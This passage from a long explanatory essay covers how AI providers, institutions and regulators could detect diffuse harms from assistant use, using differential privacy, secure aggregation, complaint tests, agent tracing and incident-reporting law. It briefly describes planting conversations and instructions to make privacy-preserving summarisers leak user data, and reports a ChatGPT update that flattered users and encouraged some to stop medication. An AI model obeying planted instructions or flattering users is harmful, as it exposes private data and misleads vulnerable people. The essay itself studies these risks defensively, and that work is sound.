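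Clio's last safeguard is a model that rates how well each summary protects privacy. Annamalai and colleagues ran it on 163 summaries from which they had extracted a user's disease. It flagged none of them and gave the top score to more than half, often citing the absence of names. But a combination of age, gender and symptoms can identify someone even when no single detail does.

Anthropic's tests gave more reassuring results. Tamkin and colleagues audited 5,000 conversations and found no private data in the clusters, but they tested Clio in normal use, without an attacker. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes how Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation group METR studied Claude conversations in spring 2026 with Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed their plans, and each institution then received results from about 250,000 conversations.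 Outside auditors could not identify any users.

Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider outsiders who plant conversations, and that wider access gives more people a reason to plant them. If they are right, users' privacy depends on how hard it is to get enough planted conversations into the sample. Anthropic has described networks with thousands of fraudulent accounts, so it may not be hard enough to protect users.

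### A limit on what anyone can learn

Differential privacy doesn't depend on judging which details are identifying. It limits how much the data of any one person can affect the published result. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are the same except that one person's data are missing from one of them, and let M be a procedure that uses some randomness to turn a dataset into a result. M is differentially private if, for every set E of possible results,

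Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. The other number, δ (delta), is a tiny allowance for cases where the limit fails, and is often zero. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, no result can be more than e (about 2.7) times as likely with a person's data as without it. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that a neighbour had appealed against a parking fine could be at most 23% sure after seeing the result, whatever else they knew.

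The usual way to protect the people behind a count is to add random noise to it. If 467 people asked for help with an appeal this week, the provider might publish 466 or 469. The chance of adding k, which can be negative, is proportional to e^(−ε|k|), so each further step from the true count is less likely by a factor of e^ε. Removing one person changes the true count by one, so it changes the probability of any published figure by at most a factor of e^ε.

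Later analysis of the published figure cannot weaken the guarantee. An analyst can run a CUSUM test on noisy weekly counts, or graph them, with no further loss of privacy. But privacy loss adds up when the provider publishes several results about the same people, so two results with ε = 1 each have a combined ε of 2.

### Summaries written from noisy keywords

Noise is harder to add to a written summary than to a count. Google's Urania system avoids this problem by writing summaries from counts (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *URANIA*).

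Urania begins like Clio but forms its clusters with a differentially private version of k-means. It adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips those whose noisy size is too small. It samples conversations from each remaining cluster, and a language model chooses up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania then counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most common keywords. Finally, a language model writes the cluster's description from those keywords alone, so it has no private details to leak, even if someone has planted a message instructing it to.

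To measure how much this reduces topic coverage, Liu and colleagues ran Urania and a simplified version of Clio on the same public collection of chats, then counted how many of the topics in the simplified Clio's summaries also appeared in Urania's. Each ε in the table is the total for all steps, including the choice of keywords.

| Total ε | Topics also found by Urania |
|---|---|
| No noise | 91% |
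| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the loosest privacy setting to 300 at the strictest. Even at the strictest setting, with a total ε of 5, including a conversation in the data can make a result up to about 148 times as likely, a far weaker guarantee than at ε = 1.

The loss is also uneven. When the total went from 17 to 14, Urania produced only 11% fewer summaries but covered 36% fewer topics, which suggests that the private clustering drops certain kinds of conversation. Liu and colleagues could not tell which kinds. For someone looking for aggregate harm, losing the same kinds repeatedly is worse than losing topics at random, because parking appeals might be missing every time.

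Language models that compared the two sets of summaries preferred Urania's 62–70% of the time, perhaps because the keywords kept them short and focused. This is only weak evidence that Urania's summaries are good, because both systems averaged less than 1.4 out of 5 when a model scored the summaries separately on how well they described particular conversations.

Annamalai and colleagues also found that Urania resisted their attack better than Clio did, even at the very loose privacy setting of ε = 25. With Claude models, the share of the attack's confident answers that were correct fell from 100% to 48%, because the noise sometimes put an unrelated disease in the summary. At ε = 50, the share rose to 65%.

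The more recent *CALLIOPE* loses less quality at strict privacy settings. It replaces the numerical clustering with a language model that proposes topics from noisy keyword counts. With more noise, fewer keywords survive and the topics become broader, but they still make sense. If no keywords survived, the topics would just be guesses about what people discuss. Running CALLIOPE on more than a million short requests cost about $175, compared with $40 for Urania.

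### Google's use of Urania on image requests

Tucker-Ray and colleagues' study of Gemini image conversations, published in November 2026, had a total differential privacy loss (ε) of at most 0.04. This means that including or removing any one conversation changes the probability of any published result by at most about 4%. Nobody at Google looked at an image or read a prompt for the study, and the researchers dropped clusters with fewer than 50 conversations.

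An ε this small is possible partly because the study used a random sample. If each conversation has a probability q of entering the sample, an analysis that is ε-private for the sample has a smaller value for the full set of conversations:

ε′ = ln[1 + q(e^ε − 1)]

With a 1% sample and ε = 1, ε′ is about 0.017, provided that nobody learns which conversations were sampled. But with a sample this small, the monitor can miss a surge in parking appeals.

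The privacy guarantee applies to each conversation separately, so it is weaker for someone with many conversations. Someone with 50 image conversations has a combined ε of up to 2, which means their data could change the probability of a given result by a factor of up to about 7.4. The researchers also couldn't tell whether 50 conversations came from one user or from 50, which is important for deciding whether a surge is coordinated. They couldn't read conversations to check the model's labels, and they describe their figures as directional rather than precise.

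### Choosing the questions first

Analysts who already know what they are looking for do not need open-ended summaries. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, October 2026) starts from a list of their questions. A language model identifies the attributes the questions depend on, such as a letter's purpose and the body it is addressed to. The system then builds categories for each attribute. It draws some from the conversations, keeping those common enough to pass a noisy threshold, and a language model suggests others that the noise may have hidden. After sorting the conversations into these categories, the system publishes an artificial table with roughly the same statistics as the real one. Analysts can query this table as often as they like without further loss of privacy.

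The researchers had a language model answer factual questions about a public collection of chats, using only what each method had released. With ε = 1, it got 63% right from SHIP's table, 45% from the best simpler table and 6% from Urania's summaries. The comparison disadvantages Urania, which was designed for exploration rather than answering set questions. Chen and colleagues also warn that their answer key used three levels of categories, as SHIP does, which may have favoured SHIP. SHIP's accuracy fell to 53% when they relaxed ε to 5, although the reduced noise should have raised it. A gap of ten points may therefore mean little, but the gap between 63% and 6% is too large to dismiss on those grounds.

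SHIP would suit a question such as "how many letters went to each public body?" It did badly on long sequences of topics within a conversation, because most sequences are too rare to be detected above the noise. Like any method with fixed questions, it would also need to be paired with a discovery method to find unexpected harms.

### How much the noise hides

For a single count, the cost of privacy is easy to work out. If one user can change the count by at most s, the standard deviation of the noise is about

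√2 × s / ε

If each user is counted once and ε = 1, the Laplace noise that differential privacy adds to a category's count has a standard deviation of 1.4. That makes no practical difference in a category with 10,000 users, but it is 7% of the count in a category with 20.

The standard deviation of the noise is much larger when each user can contribute many conversations to the count, or when one ε must cover many releases. If a user may contribute up to 50 conversations, s is 50 and the standard deviation is 71. If the provider publishes the count every week and wants ε = 1 to cover the whole year, each of the 52 releases gets an ε of 1/52, and the standard deviation is 74.

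| What ε = 1 covers | Standard deviation | Category of 10,000 | Category of 467 | Category of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One count per user, published once | 1.4 | 0.01% | 0.3% | 7% |
| Up to 50 per user, published once | 71 | 0.7% | 15% | 350% |
| One per user each week, for 52 weeks | 74 | 0.7% | 16% | 370% |
| Up to 50 per user each week, for 52 weeks | 3,700 | 37% | 790% | 18,000% |

Suppose one provider's share of the parking appeals rises from 333 a week to 467. If the noise added for privacy has a standard deviation of 74, a single week's figure would not be convincing, and a CUSUM test would need about a month to detect a rise that it could confirm in a week or two without the noise. Better privacy accounting helps a little, since a provider that uses Gaussian noise and accepts a δ of one in a million can reduce the standard deviation for 52 releases to about 39.

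Limiting each user's total contribution helps far more. The figure of 74 is based on someone who appeals against a parking fine every week of the year, but hardly anyone gets that many tickets. If the provider counts at most three appeals per user per year, one person can change the year's 52 figures by a total of only three. With the same ε = 1 for the whole year, the standard deviation of the noise in each weekly figure falls to 4.2. The limit has to apply to each user's total across all categories. For 100 vulnerable services and a limit of 20 counts per user per year across all of them, the standard deviation would be 28, still low enough to detect most surges.

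*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) proposes a system of this kind, which measures a fixed list of concepts and caps each user's total contribution. The cap provides the user-level protection that Urania lacks. It doesn't fully solve the problem of indefinite monitoring, because even a small yearly ε keeps adding up. *CALLIOPE* lists as an open problem how to update continuously without using up the privacy allowance.

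However, protection that limits the influence of a few users necessarily hides what a few users do. If a claims company drafts 400 letters from one account, the provider will count only three because of the cap. If 20 accounts under common direction write one letter each, noise with a standard deviation of 28 will hide them. The count for a harm spread thinly across thousands of people will be almost unchanged.

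### Separate rules for counting and investigating

Noisy counts from these methods would probably reveal a network as large as the 24,000 fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's case, but they would not identify which accounts to close. Urania never releases the list of conversations in a cluster, because doing so would break its privacy guarantee. Investigating a suspected network therefore requires different access rules from counting a diffuse harm.

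Noisy counts can safely be shared widely, including with researchers and the parking office, because the noise protects users no matter who sees the counts. The provider's own alarm can be more precise, because it can run on exact counts inside the system that already holds the conversations and add noise only to what leaves that system. The few staff who see the exact counts then have to be trusted, but they don't need access to the text of the conversations.

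Investigators need to know which accounts are involved, so privacy has to be protected by limiting who may look at the data, what they may see and why. Anthropic already sets limits of this kind. Its *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* says that employees who use Clio to study general usage have no access to raw conversations, and Anthropic links Clio's results to accounts only for safety work.

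It makes sense to require an alarm before opening an investigation. If staff examine accounts only after a surge exceeds its tolerance, they look at 467 accounts instead of 100 million. They can start with opening dates and payment cards, and read conversations only if those suggest a common operator. Each search should leave a record that someone outside the team can check. Lange's independent reviewers could also check these records, which would help control the power that the duty to look creates.

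### How long to keep the data

Differential privacy protects people from those who read the results. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, it does nothing about the risk of collecting all the conversations in one place. Adding noise to a published table doesn't change the stored conversations, so only deleting them protects people against a thief who breaks into the provider's servers or a court that orders the contents preserved.

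The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and to keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. Anonymous statistics fall outside the regulation, but data with the names removed is still personal if someone could reasonably work out who it describes. Under British guidance, the test is whether a "motivated intruder" could do so. Annamalai and colleagues refer to this test when they vary how many symptoms their attacker knows.

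The GDPR is more lenient about reusing data for statistics, but under its preamble, statistical results should not be used to support decisions about particular people. A provider could rely on this leniency to count parking appeals, but not to ban the accounts behind them. It would need a separate legal ground for the bans, such as its legitimate interest in preventing fraud. This legal distinction is another reason to keep counting and investigation separate.

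A CUSUM test can raise an alarm from weekly counts alone, so the provider can delete the conversations once it has counted them. It can keep the noisy weekly counts indefinitely.

Deletion does prevent analysts from asking new questions about past conversations. If an analyst notices in October that appeals have become longer, and nobody recorded their length in March, the March letters may already have been deleted. Comparing a new classifier with the old one also requires stored conversations. Under terms announced in August 2025, Anthropic would keep consumers' chats for up to five years if they allowed it to train models on them, and for 30 days otherwise. Year-on-year comparisons of the text would then cover only people who had agreed to training, who may use Claude differently from everyone else.

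Some business customers have zero-retention agreements, under which the provider deletes requests and answers as soon as it has processed them. The provider could still count requests that concern the parking office as it handles them, and keep only the count. Whether this is allowed depends on the agreement's wording, and a hospital or law firm might reasonably refuse it. But if a claims company with such an agreement sends thousands of appeals a week and the provider keeps no count, only the parking office will be able to see the surge.

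## Combining evidence from providers and affected institutions

A parking office can see a surge in appeals but can't tell which software wrote them, and each AI provider sees only the appeals its own users draft. Suppose three assistants together draft 1,000 appeals a week, as many as the office can handle. If one assistant breaks down for a few days and its users switch to the other two, those two providers see a sharp rise even though the office receives no more appeals than usual. If instead each provider's weekly count rises from about 333 to 467, the office receives 1,400 appeals, more than it can handle, but no provider can see that total.

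The providers could tell these weeks apart by adding up their counts. But a weekly count shows how much business a company has, which it would not normally tell its competitors.

### Adding up counts without revealing them

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that lets several parties learn the sum of their numbers without revealing each one. Suppose provider A drafted 520 appeals, B 460 and C 420. Each pair of providers agrees on a secret random number between 0 and 9,999. One member of the pair adds it to its count and the other subtracts it. The results wrap around like a car's odometer, so 10,000 becomes 0 and −1 becomes 9,999.

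| Provider | True count | Random numbers | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 520 | + 7,318 + 2,905 | 743 |
| B | 460 | − 7,318 + 6,441 | 9,583 |
| C | 420 | − 2,905 − 6,441 | 1,074 |
| Total | 1,400 | 0 | 1,400 |

The three numbers sent add up to 11,400, which wraps around to 1,400. Each random number appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so they all cancel. Whoever does the addition learns nothing else. B's true count could be anything from 0 to 9,999 and still produce 9,583 with the right random numbers.

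Providers can learn something about each other's counts from the total. A can subtract its own 520 and learn that B and C drafted 880 between them. If B then tells A its count, A can work out C's as well. With only two providers, each could work out the other's count from the total alone.

The basic method also fails if someone drops out halfway. Without C, the other two numbers add up to 326, a meaningless total. In 2017, Keith Bonawitz and colleagues at Google published a version that gives each participant a share of the others' secrets, so those who remain can reconstruct what is missing.

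False counts are a harder problem. If C falsely reports that it drafted no appeals, the total is 980 and the office seems to be coping. The number C sends looks as random as it would if C had reported truthfully. Even when every provider is honest, the total can be too high, because someone who drafts the same appeal with two assistants is counted twice.

### Kohli's market-wide measure

Kohli proposes measuring how similarly AI-advised investors trade. Each platform takes a client's net buying or selling for the day and divides it by what is usual for that client, so that rich clients count no more than others. It caps extreme values and adds up the results. The platforms combine their sums by secure aggregation, and a supervisor receives only the market-wide total, with random noise added for differential privacy.

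If the clients trade independently, purchases and sales mostly cancel. If they trade alike, the total swings widely from day to day. For N clients and a daily total S, the effective number of independent decision-makers is

N² / (average of S² over many days)

With a million independent clients, S is typically about 1,000 in either direction. If every pair of clients has trades with a correlation of 0.5, S is typically about 700,000 in either direction, and the formula gives an effective number of two. An estimate from 250 trading days is typically off by about 9%, even without added noise.

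Kohli tested the effect of the noise on totals from the simulated markets, scaled to represent 100,000 clients. With strong privacy protection (an ε of 0.5 for all 1,260 days together), the estimate had a median error of only 0.2%. A rule that reacted to each day's total was less reliable, because noise alone triggered it on an extra 23% of days. With 10 million clients, the noise made no difference to the estimate or the rule.

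The effective number may not be worth collecting, though. In Kohli's test of the fragility index, the correlation between clients' trades explained only 1% of the variation in the worst market falls, far less than the index did. The platforms would do better to use the same channel to report the total amount their clients buy or sell, which is the main component of that index.

A supervisor who saw this total fall sharply would know that AI-advised clients were selling, but not which platform they used or which automatic rule had triggered the sales. The total would also leave out people who ask a chatbot and then place the order themselves.

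Kohli assumes that the platforms implement the scheme correctly, and mostly leaves aside collusion between platforms and whoever collects the total. The cap limits how much one client can distort the result, but it does not stop a platform from omitting or inventing clients. Random audits against brokers' records would probably be necessary.

### Reports from people who are harmed

Providers' totals do not show who is harmed. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu et al., 2025) describes a test that looks for harmed groups using complaints. It flags a group when the group's share of complaints is more than β times its share of everyone who could have complained, where β is a chosen threshold.

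Suppose one parking office handles 10% of a country's appeals, and drivers anywhere can report a long wait. With β = 2, the alarm should go off if this office accounts for more than 20% of the reports. One version of the test works like a bet. A gambler starts with $1 and bets that the office's share is above 20%. In a simple form of the bet, each report about this office multiplies the money by 1.8, and each report about another office multiplies it by 0.8. If the share is exactly 20%, the average multiplier is

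0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1

and the gambler can't expect to gain. If the share is 40%, the money typically grows by about 11% per report.

The alarm goes off when the money reaches the number of groups divided by the acceptable chance of a false alarm. For 29 groups and a 10% chance, the threshold is $290, which would take about 56 reports to reach at a share of 40%. Unlike a CUSUM test, this test has at most a 10% chance of ever giving a false alarm, provided the reports are independent and the analyst knows the groups' true shares.

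A group may also be overrepresented because its members complain more readily. If they file at most b times as many reports per harm as the average person, their risk of harm is at least β / b times the average. For example, if a group has 1.75 times its expected share of reports (β = 1.75) and its members file up to 25% more reports per harm than average (b = 1.25), their risk is at least 1.4 times the average.

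Dai and colleagues ran the test on real American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination, in the order the reports arrived in 2021. With β = 2, the betting version flagged men aged 18–29 after 61 reports, on March 23, and boys aged 12–17 after 241 reports, on May 8. The researchers already knew which side effect to look for, so these dates show how fast the test could have confirmed a suspicion, but not when anyone would have first suspected myocarditis.

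The researchers had no data on real mortgage complaints, so they simulated complaints using data on 183,000 applicants to three large American lenders. Harm meant being refused a loan despite a healthy level of debt. With β = 1.2 and 115 groups, the betting test needed 638 reports on average when the financially healthy complained most, and the group it flagged first had 1.7 times the average risk. When people in financial trouble complained most, a faster but less rigorous version of the test sometimes performed very poorly. At β = 1.6, the groups it flagged first had an average risk only 1.05 times that of the whole population.

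The test's main weakness for aggregate harm is that it compares groups with one another. If every parking office slows down equally, none stands out, however many people complain. An analyst would also have to compare total complaints with a baseline.

Someone would also have to collect the complaints. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, knew of no system in mainstream use that gathered such reports about AI and acted on the patterns in them. They describe how complaints on social media alerted OpenAI in April 2025 to a ChatGPT update that flattered users and encouraged some to stop taking their medication. OpenAI reversed the update in about a week. But social media works only for problems that people want to share, and complaints about a slow parking office are unlikely to spread widely. A complaint button inside the assistant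 would not reach drivers who have never used the assistant, so an ombudsman would be better placed to collect the complaints.

### Tracing an agent from the website it visits

A website operator can have the opposite problem, with plenty of evidence of harm but no idea whom to contact. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) describe a misconfigured price-checking agent that overwhelms another company's service. That company has a record of the traffic, and the AI provider has a record of what the agent read, linked to an account, but neither can connect the two records.

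They propose that an authorised investigator put a unique code, such as an invented reference number, on a page the agent is about to read. The agent passes the page to its model, so the code ends up in the provider's logs. The investigator notes the time and asks each provider to search its logs for the code within a short period around that time. The provider that finds it can then warn the agent's owner or stop the agent, without showing the investigator anyone else's conversations.

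In tests with agents whose owners were not trying to hide, the search found every code that reached the model. Some codes never reached it because agents often strip or summarise a page first. Codes in visible text survived best. Codes in each of the eight best placements reached the model more than 60% of the time, even when a language model had extracted the page's content.

The method can't trace an agent if its owner runs the language model on their own hardware or if the provider keeps no logs. It also gives investigators a way to identify people, so Chocron and colleagues want providers to accept tracing requests only from authorised parties, log those requests, and review each match before acting.

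Tracing is suited to finding a fault in one agent. If a shop's website is slow because the assistants of 1,000 shoppers each opened 20 pages, tracing would lead to 1,000 people who did nothing wrong. The shop could instead use the same codes to measure its traffic, by putting them on a random sample of the pages it serves and asking each provider only for the number of matches. The providers could combine these numbers by secure aggregation, and the shop would learn roughly how much of its traffic came from assistants without learning whose assistants they were.

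### When the law requires small incidents to be added up

These methods are voluntary. Reporting laws could compel companies to look for patterns, but most of them deal with one incident at a time.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures at financial firms, is an exception. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772*, which is in force, a firm must treat several small incidents as one major incident if they happen at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the criteria for a major one. Firms must check for such patterns every month, though the smallest are exempt.

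Suppose a fault in a bank's app locks out 60,000 of its million customers for 75 minutes in March, and another 60,000 for 75 minutes in June. Neither failure is major by itself, but together they affect more than 10% of customers and last more than two hours, so the bank has to report them. *Article 4 Recurring incidents* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024) sets a nearly identical rule in EU cybersecurity law.

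California's SB 53 has no such rule. The governor announced the law in September 2025 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025), and it took effect in January 2026. Large AI developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law*, 2025). One kind of reportable incident is a catastrophic risk that has become real, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a "single incident". Gomez and colleagues found no provision for adding up smaller incidents. A state office produces a yearly summary (*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*), but it can only cover incidents that were serious enough to report.

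The EU AI Act comes closer to the idea but provides no procedure. It defines systemic risk partly as risk that can spread "at scale across the value chain", though its definition of a serious incident does not include that phrase. It also has a category for harm to people's collective interests in at least three member states. The European Commission's draft guidelines on serious incidents, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), quote that category's definition, which requires the cases to have something in common, such as the same unlawful practice, and drafting a parking appeal is not unlawful. The draft also confirms that companies need not report incidents that are not "serious".

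According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the EU's amendments to the AI Act took effect on July 27, 2026. They postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). They also gave the EU's AI Office sole supervision of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the office will receive serious incident reports. With many companies' reports in one place, the office could look for patterns across them, even if no company is required to.

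Copying DORA's rule into AI law would help with some cases where each act is already slightly wrong, such as the faked images of real people made with Grok. It would not help with parking appeals, because the rule adds up failures that share a cause within one firm, while the appeals come from several providers and nothing has failed at any of them. A law covering the appeals would have to require regular counts instead of incident reports.

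### What a shared record costs

Regulators could pool the underlying records instead of counts. American securities regulators tried this after the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. They took almost five months to publish a full account of the crash, partly because exchanges and brokers kept separate records. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the industry to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of every order, change, cancellation and trade in US-listed shares and options.

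The database took more than ten years to complete. By 2025 it cost over $200 million a year to run, several times what its planners had forecast in 2016. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the plan for splitting the cost between exchanges and brokers.

Privacy was just as contentious. In 2020 the SEC dropped its plan to collect Social Security numbers. Investors sued in 2024, arguing that the database was an unconstitutional search of people not suspected of anything. In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring individuals' names, addresses and years of birth. Regulators can still use a code to follow one customer's orders, and then ask the broker who the customer is.

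A similar database of requests to AI assistants would be far more intrusive. Someone asking for help with a parking appeal may describe a medical appointment, whereas an order for 50 shares reveals little about the person who placed it. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, observes that monitoring individual requests raises more serious privacy problems than monitoring how companies train their models, and that the law on monitoring requests is less developed than the technology.

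Sums are cheaper and safer, but they can be used only for questions that providers agreed on beforehand. Regulators can use the audit trail to reconstruct an event nobody expected. AI providers could get some of this benefit by keeping their own records for a limited time, sharing only sums, and answering specific questions after an alarm. The SEC has moved the audit trail in the same direction by backing away from collecting names, so brokers now hold customers' identities and regulators have to ask for them.

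### Competition law and the incentive to stay silent

Sharing even totals can cause legal trouble, because competitors who know one another's sales can use the information to keep prices high. The RealPage case shows that passing the information through a third party is no defence by itself. American authorities used to have guidance, written for health care but widely followed elsewhere, on which exchanges of information were safe. A third party had to run the exchange, the data had to be at least three months old, and at least five companies had to take part, with none supplying more than 25% of the data.

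AI providers could hardly have met those conditions, because one of them dominates the chatbot market and three-month-old data would be useless for an alarm about stock advice. The authorities withdrew the guidance in 2023, leaving companies less certain about what they may share. A regulator that collected the counts itself and published only totals would reduce the legal risk. Providers would face a much greater risk if they used the totals to agree on how many appeals each would draft, because agreements between competitors to limit output are usually illegal.

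Providers also have little reason to share evidence of aggregate harm. They have mostly promised to share information about attacks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Amazon's commitment to exchange "threat patterns and indicators" through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) and *AI Integrity* (2026) call for a dedicated centre where AI developers could exchange security information. *BinaryShield* (2025) offers a method in which a service that detects a suspected attack sends other services a noisy digital fingerprint of it, and they search their own logs for something similar. These approaches all start with a request that looks suspicious, so they would not detect harm built from ordinary requests such as parking appeals.

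Every provider gains from a warning about an attack because an attack threatens them all, but an overloaded parking office does them no harm. The first company to publish its count may also get the blame for a surge that its competitors helped to cause. Secure aggregation removes that risk, but it also protects the largest contributor from pressure to change. Mandatory reports might not create much pressure either. The California Legislature exempted SB 53's incident reports from the state's public records law, and LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the consequences of the reports are unclear.

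The parking office can avoid most of these obstacles by publishing its own figures every week, including the number of appeals, their typical length and the backlog. The office doesn't compete with anyone and doesn't need any provider's consent. A provider that drafted 467 appeals could then see that the office had received 1,400 and could decide only 1,000. It would know that its own users might account for as much as a third of the load, but not how many of the other 933 appeals came from its competitors' assistants.

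## Choosing a response: rules for shared resources

After the parking office publishes its figures, someone still has to work out whether drivers should send fewer appeals or the office should decide more of them. People argued about such choices long before AI, usually over pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals.

### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's reply

The best-known argument is pessimistic. In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1968) concludes that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all." He describes herdsmen who share a pasture that is open to all. Suppose there are ten of them, and one more cow earns its owner $100 but does $200 of damage by overgrazing. The damage falls equally on all ten, so the owner bears only $20 of it and comes out $80 ahead, while the other nine lose $180 between them. Every herdsman can make the same calculation, so they all keep adding cows until the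 grass is gone.

In a later article for Econlib, an economics website, Hardin limited the claim to an "unmanaged commons". That leaves open how well users could manage a commons themselves.

In a 1990 book, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described communities that had shared water, fish or forests for generations without ruining them. In southeastern Spain, for example, farmers have long divided irrigation water under water courts with elected officials, allocation rules and graduated penalties, according to the website Power Explained. Ostrom and her colleagues also ran laboratory experiments in which people who could not communicate took too much from a shared resource, and simply letting them talk reduced the overuse.

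Ostrom drew eight design principles from the long-lasting cases. The table shows how each might work on an irrigation canal and how well it fits AI-written parking appeals.

| Principle | On a canal | With AI-written appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | The group knows which farms may take water | Partial: the office knows who has a ticket, and the provider knows who has an account |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Shares depend on the water supply and on each farm's work | Poor: a provider's policy is the same for busy and idle offices |
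| Users help make the rules | Farmers can change how they divide the water | Mostly missing |
| Monitoring | Guards answer to the farmers | Partial: providers can count requests, but they answer to their owners |
| Graduated sanctions | A first offence brings a small fine | Partial: they suit a claims company that breaks a limit |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | A local water court | Weak: banned users can appeal, but an overloaded office has nowhere to complain |
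| Official recognition | The government accepts the farmers' rules | Uncertain: competition law may prevent providers from agreeing on limits |
| Several levels of organisation | Each canal has its own rules within those for the river | Barely begun: offices, providers and regulators rarely share even their counts |

The office could set a boundary by itself by giving each ticket a reference number that is good for one appeal. This limit would work no matter which assistant wrote the letter. Sanctions are less useful because independent drivers have broken no rule. If a claims company exceeds its allowance, though, a provider can warn it, then lower the allowance, then close its accounts.

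The lack of a say in the rules is harder to fix. Farmers who accept less water in a dry year have usually helped decide how to share it. An AI provider writes its own usage policy, and neither the office's staff nor the people in its queue have a say in it. Many of those people are not the provider's customers. They are also strangers to one another, unlike farmers who will meet at the same canal next year.

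A parking office also differs from a shared pasture because drivers have a right to appeal, while no herdsman has a right to an extra cow. Herdsmen are all better off if they agree to keep fewer cows, but an office that hears fewer appeals may simply be leaving more wrong fines in place.

### Who pays for each response

Most responses either reduce the number of requests or increase what the institution can handle. They differ mainly in who bears the cost.

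| Response | Effect on the 1,400 appeals | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse requests | Fewer letters, unless drivers switch to another assistant | Drivers, including those with good grounds |
| Limit requests per person | Stops one sender with 400 appeals, but not 400 drivers with one each | Heavy users |
| Charge a fee | Fewer weak appeals, and fewer strong ones from people who can't pay | Poorer drivers |
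| Let the queue grow | Some drivers give up | Everyone waiting |
| Spread requests over time | Lower peaks but the same total | Users who would have acted sooner |
| Warn the office | No direct effect, but more time to prepare | The provider, slightly |
| Add capacity | The office can decide them all | Taxpayers |

If providers refused 400 of the 1,400 appeals at random, and 30% of all appeals deserved to succeed, about 120 drivers a week would lose help with a fine they did not owe. Refusing only the weak appeals would be hard because the provider has heard only the driver's side. Refusal would do the most harm to drivers who lack the time or skill to write the letter themselves.

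Governments have mostly taken small steps so far. Schmitz and colleagues found an explicit government response in 56% of their 84 cases. In a quarter of the cases, officials introduced AI tools of their own, such as software in Brazil that helps detect fake medical certificates. In 17%, they made it harder to apply. Japanese officials, for instance, blocked some submissions to a public consultation by internet address.

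Friction is the fastest response because it needs little new equipment and often no new law. Schmitz and colleagues expect it to stop most surges, as it has before, but they warn that it disproportionately deters people who are poor or less at ease with computers. Suppose, for example, that appealing a $60 fine costs $15. A driver who cares only about the money will appeal if the chance of winning is above 15/60, or 25%, so in theory the fee deters only weak appeals. But a driver who can't spare $15 this week won't appeal even with an 80% chance of winning.

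The office could instead charge only those who lose. A driver whose chance of winning is p then gains by appealing if

60p > 15(1 − p)

which is true whenever p is above 20%. Nobody has to pay in advance, though someone who can barely afford the fine may not dare to risk owing $75. In many places it is illegal to charge people for applying for welfare at all. The fee that German ministers have discussed for urgent applications to social courts would affect many people who went to court because they were short of money.

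Bringing back the difficult paperwork that AI has made easier would also be unfair, because that paperwork deterred people who lacked time or legal knowledge.

A limit on requests per person is fairer, but the office has to know who each person is. Schmitz and colleagues therefore recommend adding digital identity checks to the most exposed services. More than 100 jurisdictions already have some form of digital identity system, though the quality varies widely. A per-person limit would not address longer letters, which were a problem in 90% of their cases, but a page limit would help. In a Dutch case about objections to property valuations, a narrower reform stopped intermediaries from collecting fees on certain requests. The cost fell mainly on the companies that profited from the objections.

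Spreading requests over time helps only when the harm comes from too many arriving at once, as with share sales and page requests. Suppose an appeals office can handle 1,000 appeals a week and usually receives 900. If 500 extra appeals arrive at once, it needs five weeks to clear them. If the AI provider held some of them back, the office would still need at least five weeks, and part of the queue would be on the provider's servers, where the office couldn't see it.

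Adding capacity takes time, but even a small increase greatly shortens waits in a busy office. In the simple queue, an office that can finish 100 cases a day and receives 99 takes an average of one day per case. If it can finish 105, the average falls to a sixth of a day. This is the best argument for warning an office early, since it could hire one or two people before the queue grew too long. Larger changes, such as replacing free-form letters with structured forms, can take years and sometimes require new laws. Schmitz and colleagues suggest that governments audit their services and settle the legal questions now, because friction may be the only option left once a surge begins.

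### Charging crawlers

Charging for access raises fewer fairness problems when large companies pay. The Wikimedia Foundation, for example, has signed paid-access deals with Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and others. Reader donations had been covering the cost of serving AI companies' crawlers.

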